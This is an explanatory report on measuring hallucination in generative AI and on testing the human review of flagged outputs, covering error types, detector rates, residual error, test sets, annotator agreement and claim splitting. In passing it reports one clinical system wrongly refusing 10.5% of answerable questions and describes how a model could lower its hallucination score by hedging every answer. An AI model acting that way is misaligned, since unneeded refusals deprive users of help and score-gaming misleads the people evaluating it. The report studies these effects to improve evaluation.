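# Measuring hallucination and testing human review in generative AI evaluation

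## What is measured in hallucination testing and human review

A hallucination is output that an AI model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source material. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and many products that summarise records, draft letters or answer questions from an organisation's files. Organisations that use these products usually have software flag outputs that look unreliable and a person read some or all of the output before anyone acts on it. Testing this arrangement means measuring how often the model makes errors, how many of them the software flags, and how many both the software and the reader miss.

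### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the distribution the model has learned from a particular answer, which is one sample from it. Readers often confuse the two. Because each answer is a sample, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

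In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. They then fine-tune these weights with example answers and human ratings, which steers the output towards what people find helpful. After that the weights stay fixed, so anything newer, such as this morning's policy document, has to be included in the prompt.

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

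Mistakes in the training text explain some of this, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining on error-free text would still produce falsehoods. They compare writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge of this kind: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Test that classifier on a half-and-half mixture of valid statements from the training data and random false ones, and the following holds:

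error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A birthday can't be inferred from a name, so a classifier without that date in its training data does little better than chance, and the lower bound on the model's error rate is high. Grammar follows patterns, so the misclassification rate is low and the bound is almost zero. Fluency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can write a grammatical sentence that contains the wrong date.

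The result gives a rule of thumb in a stylised setting. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because these recur constantly in the data. The bound applies only to pretrained models. Later training reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some persist because the usual scoring of models rewards guessing.

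Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated, partly because they treat abstention differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out a theorem from computability theory showing that, for any computable model, someone can construct a question-and-answer function that the model gets wrong somewhere. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The theorem allows exactly one correct output for each question, so it counts an abstention as a failure, while OpenAI does not. Neither position gives the hallucination rate for a particular product on a particular task, which has to be measured.

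### Factuality errors, faithfulness errors and omissions

Take an invented leaflet:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1929. It treats many bacterial infections and does nothing against viruses. Anyone allergic to penicillin must not take it.

And three summaries of it:

- **A.** Fleming discovered penicillin in 1929. It works against many bacterial infections, has no effect on viruses, and is unsafe for people allergic to it.
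- **B.** Penicillin, which earned Fleming a share of a Nobel Prize, works against many bacterial infections but not against viruses. People allergic to it must not take it.
- **C.** Penicillin works against many bacterial infections but has no effect on viruses.

Summary A contains a factuality error, a statement that is wrong about the world: Fleming made the discovery in 1928. The leaflet has the wrong year and the summary repeats it, so A is perfectly faithful. Summary B contains a faithfulness error, a statement that the supplied document does not support. The Nobel Prize is real, and the leaflet does not mention it. Summary C has no false or unsupported sentence in it and could do the most harm of the three, because the allergy warning is gone. That is an omission: information that the output should have contained. (B and C also drop the year of discovery, which few patients will miss.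 What counts as an omission depends on what the summary is for.)

A tester who checks these summaries against an encyclopaedia will fail A and pass B, while one who checks them against the leaflet will pass A and fail B. Both will pass C unless they also check for omissions. Many real errors are of two kinds at once. For example, a summary recommending penicillin for influenza would be false and would contradict the leaflet.

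Researchers also sort errors into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they define these terms differently. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain, which may well be true. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Summary B is an extrinsic hallucination under the first definition but not a hallucination under the second.

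*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) tries to settle such cases by making the standard explicit. It defines output as hallucinated if it implies claims that are false according to a stated reference and a stated policy for resolving conflicts between sources. This works well for summary A, which is not hallucinated if the policy ranks the leaflet above the encyclopaedia. It works less well for B, because the leaflet doesn't mention the Nobel Prize, and a tester would still have to decide whether to treat a claim missing from the leaflet as false.

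### The dispute over the word

Many writers dislike the term "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the production of incorrect details that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect. NIST, the American standards institute, also uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which defines it as confidently stated but erroneous or false content. The framework also records the complaint that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software.

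Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a schizophrenia journal, wants harsher terms. He asked ChatGPT for literature on a brain region and received five references. The first was real but irrelevant, and he could not trace three of the other four. He calls these fabrications and falsifications, terms from the official American definition of research misconduct, and he accepts "confabulation" if one assumes no malicious intent. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, object that "hallucination" stigmatises people who experience real hallucinations, and they propose "AI misinformation".

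Some researchers use "confabulation" for a narrower class of error than "hallucination", but they disagree about which class, and this matters more for measurement than the choice of metaphor. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for answers that stay wrong whatever anyone changes when running the model. These definitions are nearly opposite, so a published "confabulation rate" means little without its definition. This report uses "hallucination" for the broad category because it is the more common word, despite its faults.

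### Retrieval, judges, detectors and reviewers

Retrieval-augmented generation is a common way to reduce hallucination. The software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. This also gives testers a definite text to compare the answer with, though the text itself may be wrong. If the search returns an outdated guideline, a faithful answer will repeat the outdated advice, much as summary A repeated the wrong year.

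*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the British medicines regulator MHRA, describes a test of SmartGuideline, a system that answers clinicians' questions from national clinical guidance and withholds an answer when it finds no relevant material. In 333 tests it produced no major hallucinations, meaning ones that could plausibly mislead a clinical decision. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, produced 6 in 80 tests (7.5%). But SmartGuideline wrongly reported in 35 cases (10.5%) that it lacked the information to answer, which GPT-4o never did. The hallucination rate does not measure these omissions. MHRA attributes the omissions to very strict guardrails, and the developer reduced them after the workshop. Some participants thought a missing fact could be as harmful as an invented one, particularly when the clinician does not know that something is missing.

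People read and labelled all of those outputs by hand, which is slow. Many evaluations therefore use a judge, a second language model that labels outputs as correct, wrong or unsupported. A detector scores or flags outputs while the system is in use, when nobody has the right answer available. The detector that Farquhar and colleagues built runs the same question several times, groups answers that share a meaning, and treats wide variation in meaning as a warning. Because it relies on answers varying from run to run, it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

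Judges and detectors both make mistakes, so testers compare their verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts that testers treat as true. These labels usually come from careful human readers.

The detector is often backed up by a human in the loop, a person who checks an output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The workshop participants relied heavily on this safeguard, but they also warned that experienced reviewers miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Whoever decides to deploy the system needs an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use, supported by evidence that consists largely of rates.

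### The two-by-two table and the three quantities

Reports often conflate three rates. The hallucination rate describes the model's raw output. The detector's accuracy describes how well its flags match the actual errors. The residual error rate is the share of outputs still wrong after every detector and reviewer has acted, and is the rate that affects the people who receive those outputs.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between measuring hallucination and testing human review. A housing charity uses a language model to draft replies to tenants from its policy documents. A detector flags suspicious drafts, staff review the flagged ones, and the rest are sent unread. To test this process, the charity has specialists label 200 drafts, both flagged and unflagged.

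| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| **Unflagged** | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The bottom row gives the prevalence, the share of outputs that are actually hallucinated. Here it is 20 of 200, or 10%. Because the total includes every draft, this is also the system's hallucination rate.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated down a column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated drafts that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound drafts that it doesn't flag, 162 of 180, or 90%, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. Flag precision is calculated across the top row and is the share of flagged drafts that are hallucinated, 16 of 34, or 47%. A reviewer who opens a flagged draft is therefore slightly more likely than not to find nothing wrong with it, even though the detector's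 sensitivity and specificity both seem respectable.

Flag precision also changes with prevalence, even when the detector stays the same. If only 1% of drafts were hallucinated, or 20 in 2,000, the detector would still flag 16 of them, along with 198 of the 1,980 sound drafts. Flag precision would drop to 16 in 214, about 7%.

A single accuracy figure does not show most of this. The detector is right on 178 of the 200 drafts, or 89%. Software that never flagged anything would be right on 180, or 90%, but would find no errors.

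Now add the staff. Their catch rate is the share of erroneous drafts shown to them that they correct or reject. Say they are in a hurry and correct 4 of the 16, a catch rate of 25%. Twelve errors pass the reviewers and another 4 never reached them, so 16 wrong replies go out: a residual error rate of 8%, against 10% with no safeguards at all. The detector did its job reasonably well and the tenants barely benefited. With more time the staff correct 12 of the 16, and the residual falls to 8 in 200, or 4%. Even flawless reviewers could not get it below 2%, because they never see the 4 drafts that the detector missed. As long as people review only flagged drafts, and their corrections introduce no new mistakes, the arithmetic is:

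residual error rate = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity × catch rate)

Next, the charity switches to a better model with half the hallucination rate, 10 wrong drafts in 200. The remaining errors are subtle rather than obvious. The detector flags 4 of the 10, and the same careful staff correct 2 of those. Eight wrong replies go out, as before, so the tenants are no better off, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of 5% instead of 10%.

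The charity could see this only because its specialists had also labelled the unflagged drafts. Labelling only the flagged drafts would have cost about a sixth as much. On the first model, it would have found 16 hallucinations, all in flagged drafts, so the detector would have appeared to miss none.

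## Deciding what counts as an error and what to test on

Before the housing charity's specialists could label 200 drafts, someone had to decide what they should mark as wrong. This involves four choices: what to check the output against, how much text to judge at a time, how serious a mistake has to be, and whether missing information counts. Each choice can change the measured hallucination rate a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

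### The reference and the unit

As with the penicillin summaries, drafts can be checked against real-world facts or against a given document. The voluntary guidelines in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), allow for both. The charity would do best to check drafts against its policy documents, and to check those documents separately against housing law. If its specialists checked drafts only against the law, errors caused by an outdated policy would look like faults in the model, and changing the model would not fix them.

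Even with a document as the reference, "faithful" can mean either that the document supports the output or only that it doesn't contradict it. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, warns in its report *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems* (2025) that faithfulness metrics differ in which of these they measure. Suppose the charity's repairs policy gives no deadline and a draft promises a visit within five days. The draft would fail a test for support but pass a test for contradiction. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, counts added clinical information as a hallucination if the reference text neither contains nor entails it. This definition allows ordinary inference, so a summary may call someone a former smoker if the record says she gave up smoking in 2020.

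The unit is the piece of text that gets a single verdict, which may be a whole answer, a sentence or a claim. Sentences are easy to count, but one sentence can contain several claims. The second sentence of summary A, on what penicillin treats and who should avoid it, contains three. A per-sentence error rate also falls if the model pads its answers with harmless sentences. A verdict on the whole answer is closest to what the reader experiences, because one false claim in a letter can mislead a tenant. However, it makes long answers look worse than short ones.

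A system's final answer can also be right by luck. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a system at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. SoftServe, a consulting firm, compared both the facts and the recommendations with experts' answers on about 100 past reports. In some cases the system got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, probably because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, which could change the recommendation for another patient.

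### Severity and omissions

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example of severity grading. The team had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mostly mock medical consultations, in 18 experiments of 25 transcripts each. Fifty doctors labelled the notes on CREOLA, a platform the team built for the purpose.

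Two doctors read each note. They marked a sentence in the note as hallucinated if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as omitted if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
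|---|---|---|
| **Sentences checked** | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| **Errors** | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| **Major errors** | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| **Errors per note** | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| **Major errors per note** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The choice of unit matters a lot here. A rate of 1.47% sounds tiny, but the notes averaged 29 sentences, and 191 hallucinated sentences spread over 450 notes could have affected as many as 42% of them. (The true share is lower, because some notes had several.)

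Asgari and colleagues compare an omission rate of 3.45% with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and correctly conclude that omissions are more common. But the percentages understate the gap because they have different denominators. Omissions are counted against the sentences in the transcript, which averaged 110 and included small talk that belongs in no note, so the omission rate is low. Counted per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations.

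They also conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, since a larger share of hallucinations than of omissions were major. That is true per error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A clinician who corrected every hallucination but no omissions would have left 77% of the major errors in place.

For major errors, the team then estimated the risk by combining likelihood with consequence, as manufacturers do for medical devices. Consequences range from a minor injury to one patient, with quick recovery, to the death or permanent incapacity of several. Likelihood ranges from under 1% to over 90%. Twenty-five notes are too few to measure the lowest likelihoods, because one error in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, and a fault that affects 5% of notes has more than a one-in-four chance of not appearing in the sample.

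The 1.47% hallucination rate pools 18 experiments, so it does not describe any one system. One of those experiments first broke the transcript into separate facts and produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, and another assessed notes written by clinicians. The two best prompts did far better. One produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. But the team found these prompts by trying many versions on the same small set of transcripts, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new consultations. All of the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving.

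Few other studies of medical summaries grade harm. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, only one of 30 reviewed studies analysed risks to patients. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, though a low average can hide a few dangerous errors. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapt failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, a method safety engineers use to list and rank the ways a system can fail.

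Counting omissions requires a list of what the output should have contained, and someone should write it before seeing any outputs. The discharge-instructions study limits omissions to clinically important information that the patient needs for safe care, which keeps trivia out of the count. Some items on the list matter more than others. AI Verify Foundation points out that a standard quality score may give every claim in a source equal weight, so a colonoscopy summary could score well even if it left out the number of polyps, an omission that might make it useless. For the charity, the list would include deadlines, eligibility conditions and the right to appeal.

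### Building a test set

Past inputs are usually the best material because they show what people ask and how they phrase it, but they need preparation. Changi General Hospital had years of patient records, but experts had to add new annotations before anyone could use them for automated testing. Other organisations may have to remove names first. The charity should draw past letters at random, since the ones its staff remember are likely to be unusual.

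A new system has no past inputs, so testers create synthetic ones. Verify AI, a testing firm, used a language model to generate questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot. This takes little effort, but the questions tend to reuse the document's vocabulary and cover only what it answers. Real users may write differently. A tenant with a housing problem, for example, is more likely to write three paragraphs about mould without using the word "disrepair".

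Edge cases are rare or awkward inputs that a random sample would probably miss. To test a chatbot at Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent types of traveller, then generated large numbers of prompts written as those travellers. Another firm, Resaro, inserted numerical and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant.

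If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a failure, an evaluator needs about 92,000 prompts per category of risk to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one. In an essay printed in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance.

Out-of-scope questions are ones that the system should decline, such as a tenant asking the charity for advice on a divorce. A system that declines everything would pass a test made up only of these questions, so testers also need to measure false refusals. Changi Airport's testers did this by calculating the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's remit and covered by its documents. SmartGuideline's 35 wrongful refusals were errors of this type.

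Testers should report the results for each kind of material separately. A test set designed to provoke errors is useful for finding faults, but its error rate does not measure how often errors occur in ordinary use.

### Removing the answer from the documents

The hardest questions to decline are those that sound as though the documents should answer them. A system may find passages on the right topic, none of which contains the answer, and fill the gap from what the model absorbed in training. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, built a software library, KnowOrNot, that creates this situation deliberately:

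1. The software splits the source documents into sentences, and a language model lists the separate facts in each.
2. The model writes one question and one answer for every fact. (For two of their four collections, Foo and colleagues used questions and answers that the government had already published.)
3. Filters discard questions that are too similar in keywords or meaning, so that, ideally, only one entry in the collection answers each question.
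4. The software takes a question, removes its entry from the collection, and puts the question to the model with material from the remaining entries. It repeats this for every question.
5. A judge labels each response as an abstention or an answer. It compares any answer with the one in the removed entry and grades it as equivalent, acceptable despite minor gaps, or unacceptable.
6. People label a sample of the responses to check the judge.

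The correct response is always to abstain, so nobody has to write an answer key. In grading, any factual error makes an answer unacceptable, as does omitting a deadline, eligibility condition or safety warning. An omission counts as minor only if the user would do essentially the same thing without the missing detail.

Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore's rules on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. In the basic prompt, they told the model to cite a fact from the supplied material, or to write "no citation" if it found nothing relevant. In the strict prompt, they told it to use only that material, and to say that it did not know if it could not answer from it. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

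| Prompt | Material supplied | Abstained | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | None | 6 | 78 | 247 (75%) |
| **Basic** | All remaining entries | 88 | 64 | 179 (54%) |
| **Basic** | Five most similar entries | 133 | 59 | 139 (42%) |
| **Strict** | All remaining entries | 163 | 42 | 126 (38%) |
| **Strict** | Five most similar entries | 201 | 43 | 87 (26%) |

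Under the strict prompt with five entries, the model abstained on 61% of the questions, the highest rate in the study, and still gave an unacceptable answer to about a quarter of them. It abstained less often when given every remaining entry instead of five. Even under the strict prompt, the model could not reliably identify which questions it could answer correctly. Two-thirds of the answers it still gave were unacceptable, only slightly below the three-quarters under the basic prompt with no material.

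The model also gave 43 acceptable answers under the strict prompt with five entries, although the removal was meant to leave nothing to support them. Like summary B, these answers are largely true but unfaithful. An organisation that has promised to answer only from its own policies should count them as errors.

These figures describe one model from November 2024, and Foo and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The filters only compare questions for similarity, so the remaining entries may still together imply the missing answer. A model that inferred the answer from them would fail the test even though it reasoned correctly. The procedure also rewards a model that always refuses, so anyone who uses it should ask each question twice, once with the entry in place and once without it.

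### What testers chose in Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included bank tools, a coding assistant and a recruitment screener, and 12 of the 17 had a human in the loop. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how people test but not how well the applications performed.

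Each organisation chose the risks to test. Inaccuracy, which included incomplete and inconsistent output, was the most common choice, for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, such as those on investment advice, were each chosen for 9. Unfair bias was chosen for only 5, but it was the main concern for the recruitment screener.

Testers used ready-made benchmarks on only 5 of the 17 applications, mostly to check for general risks such as toxic content. Public benchmarks contain no questions about a particular bank's internal documents, so they can't measure whether a system answers such questions correctly. Testers more often used simulated edge cases (10 applications) and test sets written for the particular use (9), and they tried hostile prompts on 7 applications. Most used a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or generating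 suitable data, by far the most common difficulty.

Nearly every team scored outputs using human reviewers, language models as judges, or both. The foundation's text gives 14 applications for judges and 13 for humans, but its table reverses these figures. Nine or ten teams also used fixed rules, which suit extracted facts such as dates and amounts. For the colonoscopy system, for example, SoftServe's scripts compared each extracted fact with the expert's version, so that step needed no judge.

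The people in these counts evaluated the application and were not evaluated themselves. The foundation's report describes no test of how well a human in the loop caught errors, even though 12 applications relied on one. The pilot's rules made this omission likely because they limited the exercise to technical testing of the application. At Changi General Hospital, the aim was to make automated scoring reliable enough that staff would not have to review every case.

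The report's closest advice is to watch where users ignore or overrule the output. That is worth doing, but it reveals only the errors that people noticed. The log records an approved error the same way as an approved sound output, so it cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch. The pilot's successor, a sandbox that IMDA and the foundation opened in July 2025, may go further. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) includes lack of human oversight among the risks that the sandbox's tests cover.

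### How test sets go wrong

Many test sets do not resemble the work that the system will do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review covering 30 medical summarisation studies. Half of them used intensive-care data, 87% covered only English text, and only two tested their system on data from an institution or population not involved in its development. A low error rate on intensive-care records is weak evidence that a system will be accurate on a family doctor's notes. A test set of real inputs can also be too small. After testing on 100 reports, SoftServe and the hospital concluded that a sample of that size could not capture how much the reports vary.

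Reference answers can be wrong or go out of date. Foo and colleagues took their driving questions from a police handbook whose file name gives March 2020 as its last update, five years before they published. If a rule changed in between, their test would mark the current rule as an error. At Changi General Hospital, SoftServe ran four of its five planned checks during the pilot, leaving out the check that the experts' reference answers were internally consistent. It also found that its code for the guidelines left out some edge cases. Keeping a source and a date with every reference answer makes such problems easier to find, because the tester can recheck the answers whenever the source changes.

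A model may also have seen the test questions in training, in which case a good score may reflect memory more than ability. Foo and colleagues argue that test sets written for one use are less likely to have this problem. Using private material also helps. Foo and colleagues took their own questions from public government pages and have since published the set, so newer models may have trained on it. The consultations that Asgari and colleagues used are public too. The charity's past letters have never been online, and they will remain a fair test as long as the people who write the prompts work from a different batch.

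## Scoring the outputs

The housing charity now has a test set and a definition of an error, and it has to apply that definition to every draft. People usually label a sample first, and software then scores the rest.

### Labelling by hand

Annotators, the people who label outputs, need written criteria. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* sorts the criteria used for medical summaries into seven groups, including hallucination, omission, fluency and the amount of revision a text needs. Each group needs its own question, because evaluators cannot calculate a hallucination rate from a rating that combines them.

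The criteria also need to cover borderline cases, such as hedged wrong answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on hallucination detection, counts a wrong answer as an error but not as a hallucination if the model shows hesitation or says it doesn't know. Under that rule, a model could lower its hallucination rate by adding "I'm not certain, but" to every answer. A tenant given a wrong deadline might act on it despite the hedge, so the charity should probably count hedged wrong answers as errors.

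Two people then label the same drafts without seeing each other's verdicts or a judge's. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a dataset in four languages, annotators first attended a training session with examples of each type of error. Finally, a third person or the two annotators together settle the disagreements, a step called adjudication.

Testers should measure agreement before adjudication. For *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of labelled summaries, annotators worked alone and then discussed their differences. First-round agreement was sometimes as low as zero, and discussion raised it considerably. Agreement measured after discussion shows that these annotators could settle on a verdict, but another pair using the same criteria might settle on a different one.

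Double labelling is expensive, and some studies apply it to only part of their data. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), one annotator labelled all 900 answers and a second labelled 300 of them to measure reliability. The study used only the first annotator's labels as its reference labels.

### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Suppose two of the charity's specialists label 200 claims from its drafts:

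| | Second: hallucinated | Second: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: hallucinated** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **First: sound** | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 180 claims, or 90%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two annotators, asks how much of this exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

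Each specialist calls 90% of the claims sound and 10% hallucinated. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "sound" on 81% of claims (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "hallucinated" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Their observed agreement is 90%, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

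Kappa is low because nearly all the agreement is on sound claims, which make up most of the sample. Of the 30 claims that at least one specialist marked as hallucinated, both marked only 10. If the sample had been balanced, with 90 claims that both called sound, 90 that both called hallucinated and 20 on which they disagreed, agreement would still have been 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common hallucinations are in the sample as well as on the annotators.

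Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as twice the product of the two labels' average shares. For the specialists that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, and AC1 comes to 0.88, twice the kappa. AC1 is less sensitive to prevalence, but its high value here is misleading because the specialists mostly disagree about which claims are hallucinated. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark, reports AC1 values of 0.89 and 0.91 for its two datasets. At least two of its three annotators marked 96% of the items in one and 98% in the other as hallucinated, and if all three had marked every item that way without reading it, AC1 would have been 1.

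Reporting both kappa and AC1 helps show whether unbalanced labels affect an agreement score. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of Arabic and English answers, compared GPT-4o's labels with an expert's on 180 items and found that both measures were 0.82. The two coincide when the labels are roughly balanced, so imbalance does not explain that score.

Reported agreement in recent datasets ranges from about 0.2 to 0.98, and much of the difference seems to come from the task. Agreement is highest when annotators compare a short answer with a known correct one. *Halluscoring 2026* reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 across 17 models, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reports 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88.

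Agreement falls when annotators have to make finer distinctions. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated and 0.80 for the detailed type of error. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) notes that the two annotators of RAGTruth, an older dataset, agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the marked passages. *FaithBench* uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.75 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content, but 0.58 when a "questionable" category was included between them.

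The lowest figures come from difficult material. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) favoured answers that shared few words with the reference answer, and its annotators reached only 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more people. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), which covers story summaries, kappa between ordinary annotators' and experts' labels was 0.2 to 0.4. The experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Expert labels are better evidence than ordinary ones, but they are also incomplete.

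The charity should expect agreement closer to these lower figures, because its letters are free text with many claims each. If its specialists reach 0.44, they should read the 20 disputed claims, rewrite the criteria that caused the disputes, and label a new batch.

### Checking an output claim by claim

Most automated scoring of long outputs follows four steps:

1. A language model splits the output into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "It does nothing against viruses" becomes "Penicillin does nothing against viruses".
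2. The software finds evidence for each claim, either in a supplied document or by searching a larger collection.
3. A judge decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The software computes the share of claims that passed.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach by checking biographies against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of the facts in the biographies that ChatGPT wrote at the time. Because Wikipedia covers few topics in depth, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to send queries to Google Search and reason over the results. This checker, SAFE, agreed with paid annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

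Later work has improved the individual steps. *VeriScore*, by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, so advice and opinions aren't counted. FaithJudge, the method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), gives the judge human-labelled examples of hallucinations. On FaithBench's summaries, its best judge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 84%, higher than the existing methods in the comparison. Pooling the verdicts of several models did no better than using the best model alone. The labels may account for some of the remaining 16%, since the annotators disagreed on borderline cases and some labels were plainly wrong. Testers can correct a measured hallucination rate for a judge's mistakes, as the next section explains.

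The fourth step should produce two numbers:

factual precision = accurate claims in the output / all claims in the output

completeness = expected claims that the output gets right / all expected claims

Suppose a tenant should learn eight listed facts from a letter, and the draft makes five claims, four of which are accurate and on the list. Its factual precision is 80% and its completeness is 50%. IMDA uses a slightly different formula for completeness, which divides the number of accurate claims in the output by the number of facts on the list. This works only if every accurate claim is on the list. A draft with five accurate claims, three of them on a list of four facts, would score 125% by IMDA's formula, although it covers only 75% of what the tenant needs.

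Completeness is harder to measure when nobody has written an expected answer. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit that IMDA describes, extracts key phrases from the source document, turns them into questions, and asks a language model to answer them from the summary alone. The share it answers correctly is the completeness score. Because software chooses the key phrases, the method can miss an allergy warning that a nurse would put first. A summary that copies the source word for word scores perfectly on both measures, so IMDA also suggests measuring length.

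### How the splitting method changes the score

IMDA illustrates splitting with a shop's answer about wireless headphones. A customer can get a refund but must return them within 14 days; she pays for shipping; and the shop will process her full refund within five to seven business days of receipt. IMDA divides this into five claims. Suppose the shop in fact allows 30 days, and everything else is right:

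| How the tester splits the answer | Units | Wrong | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Sentences | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| IMDA's claims | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Smallest possible claims | 8 | 1 | 88% |

The last row counts "the headphones are wireless" and "the refund is full" as separate claims. The score has gone from 0% to 88%, although the answer and its error have not changed. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that FActScore also changes with the splitting method. Two systems' scores are comparable only if the tester splits both outputs with the same method, model and prompt.

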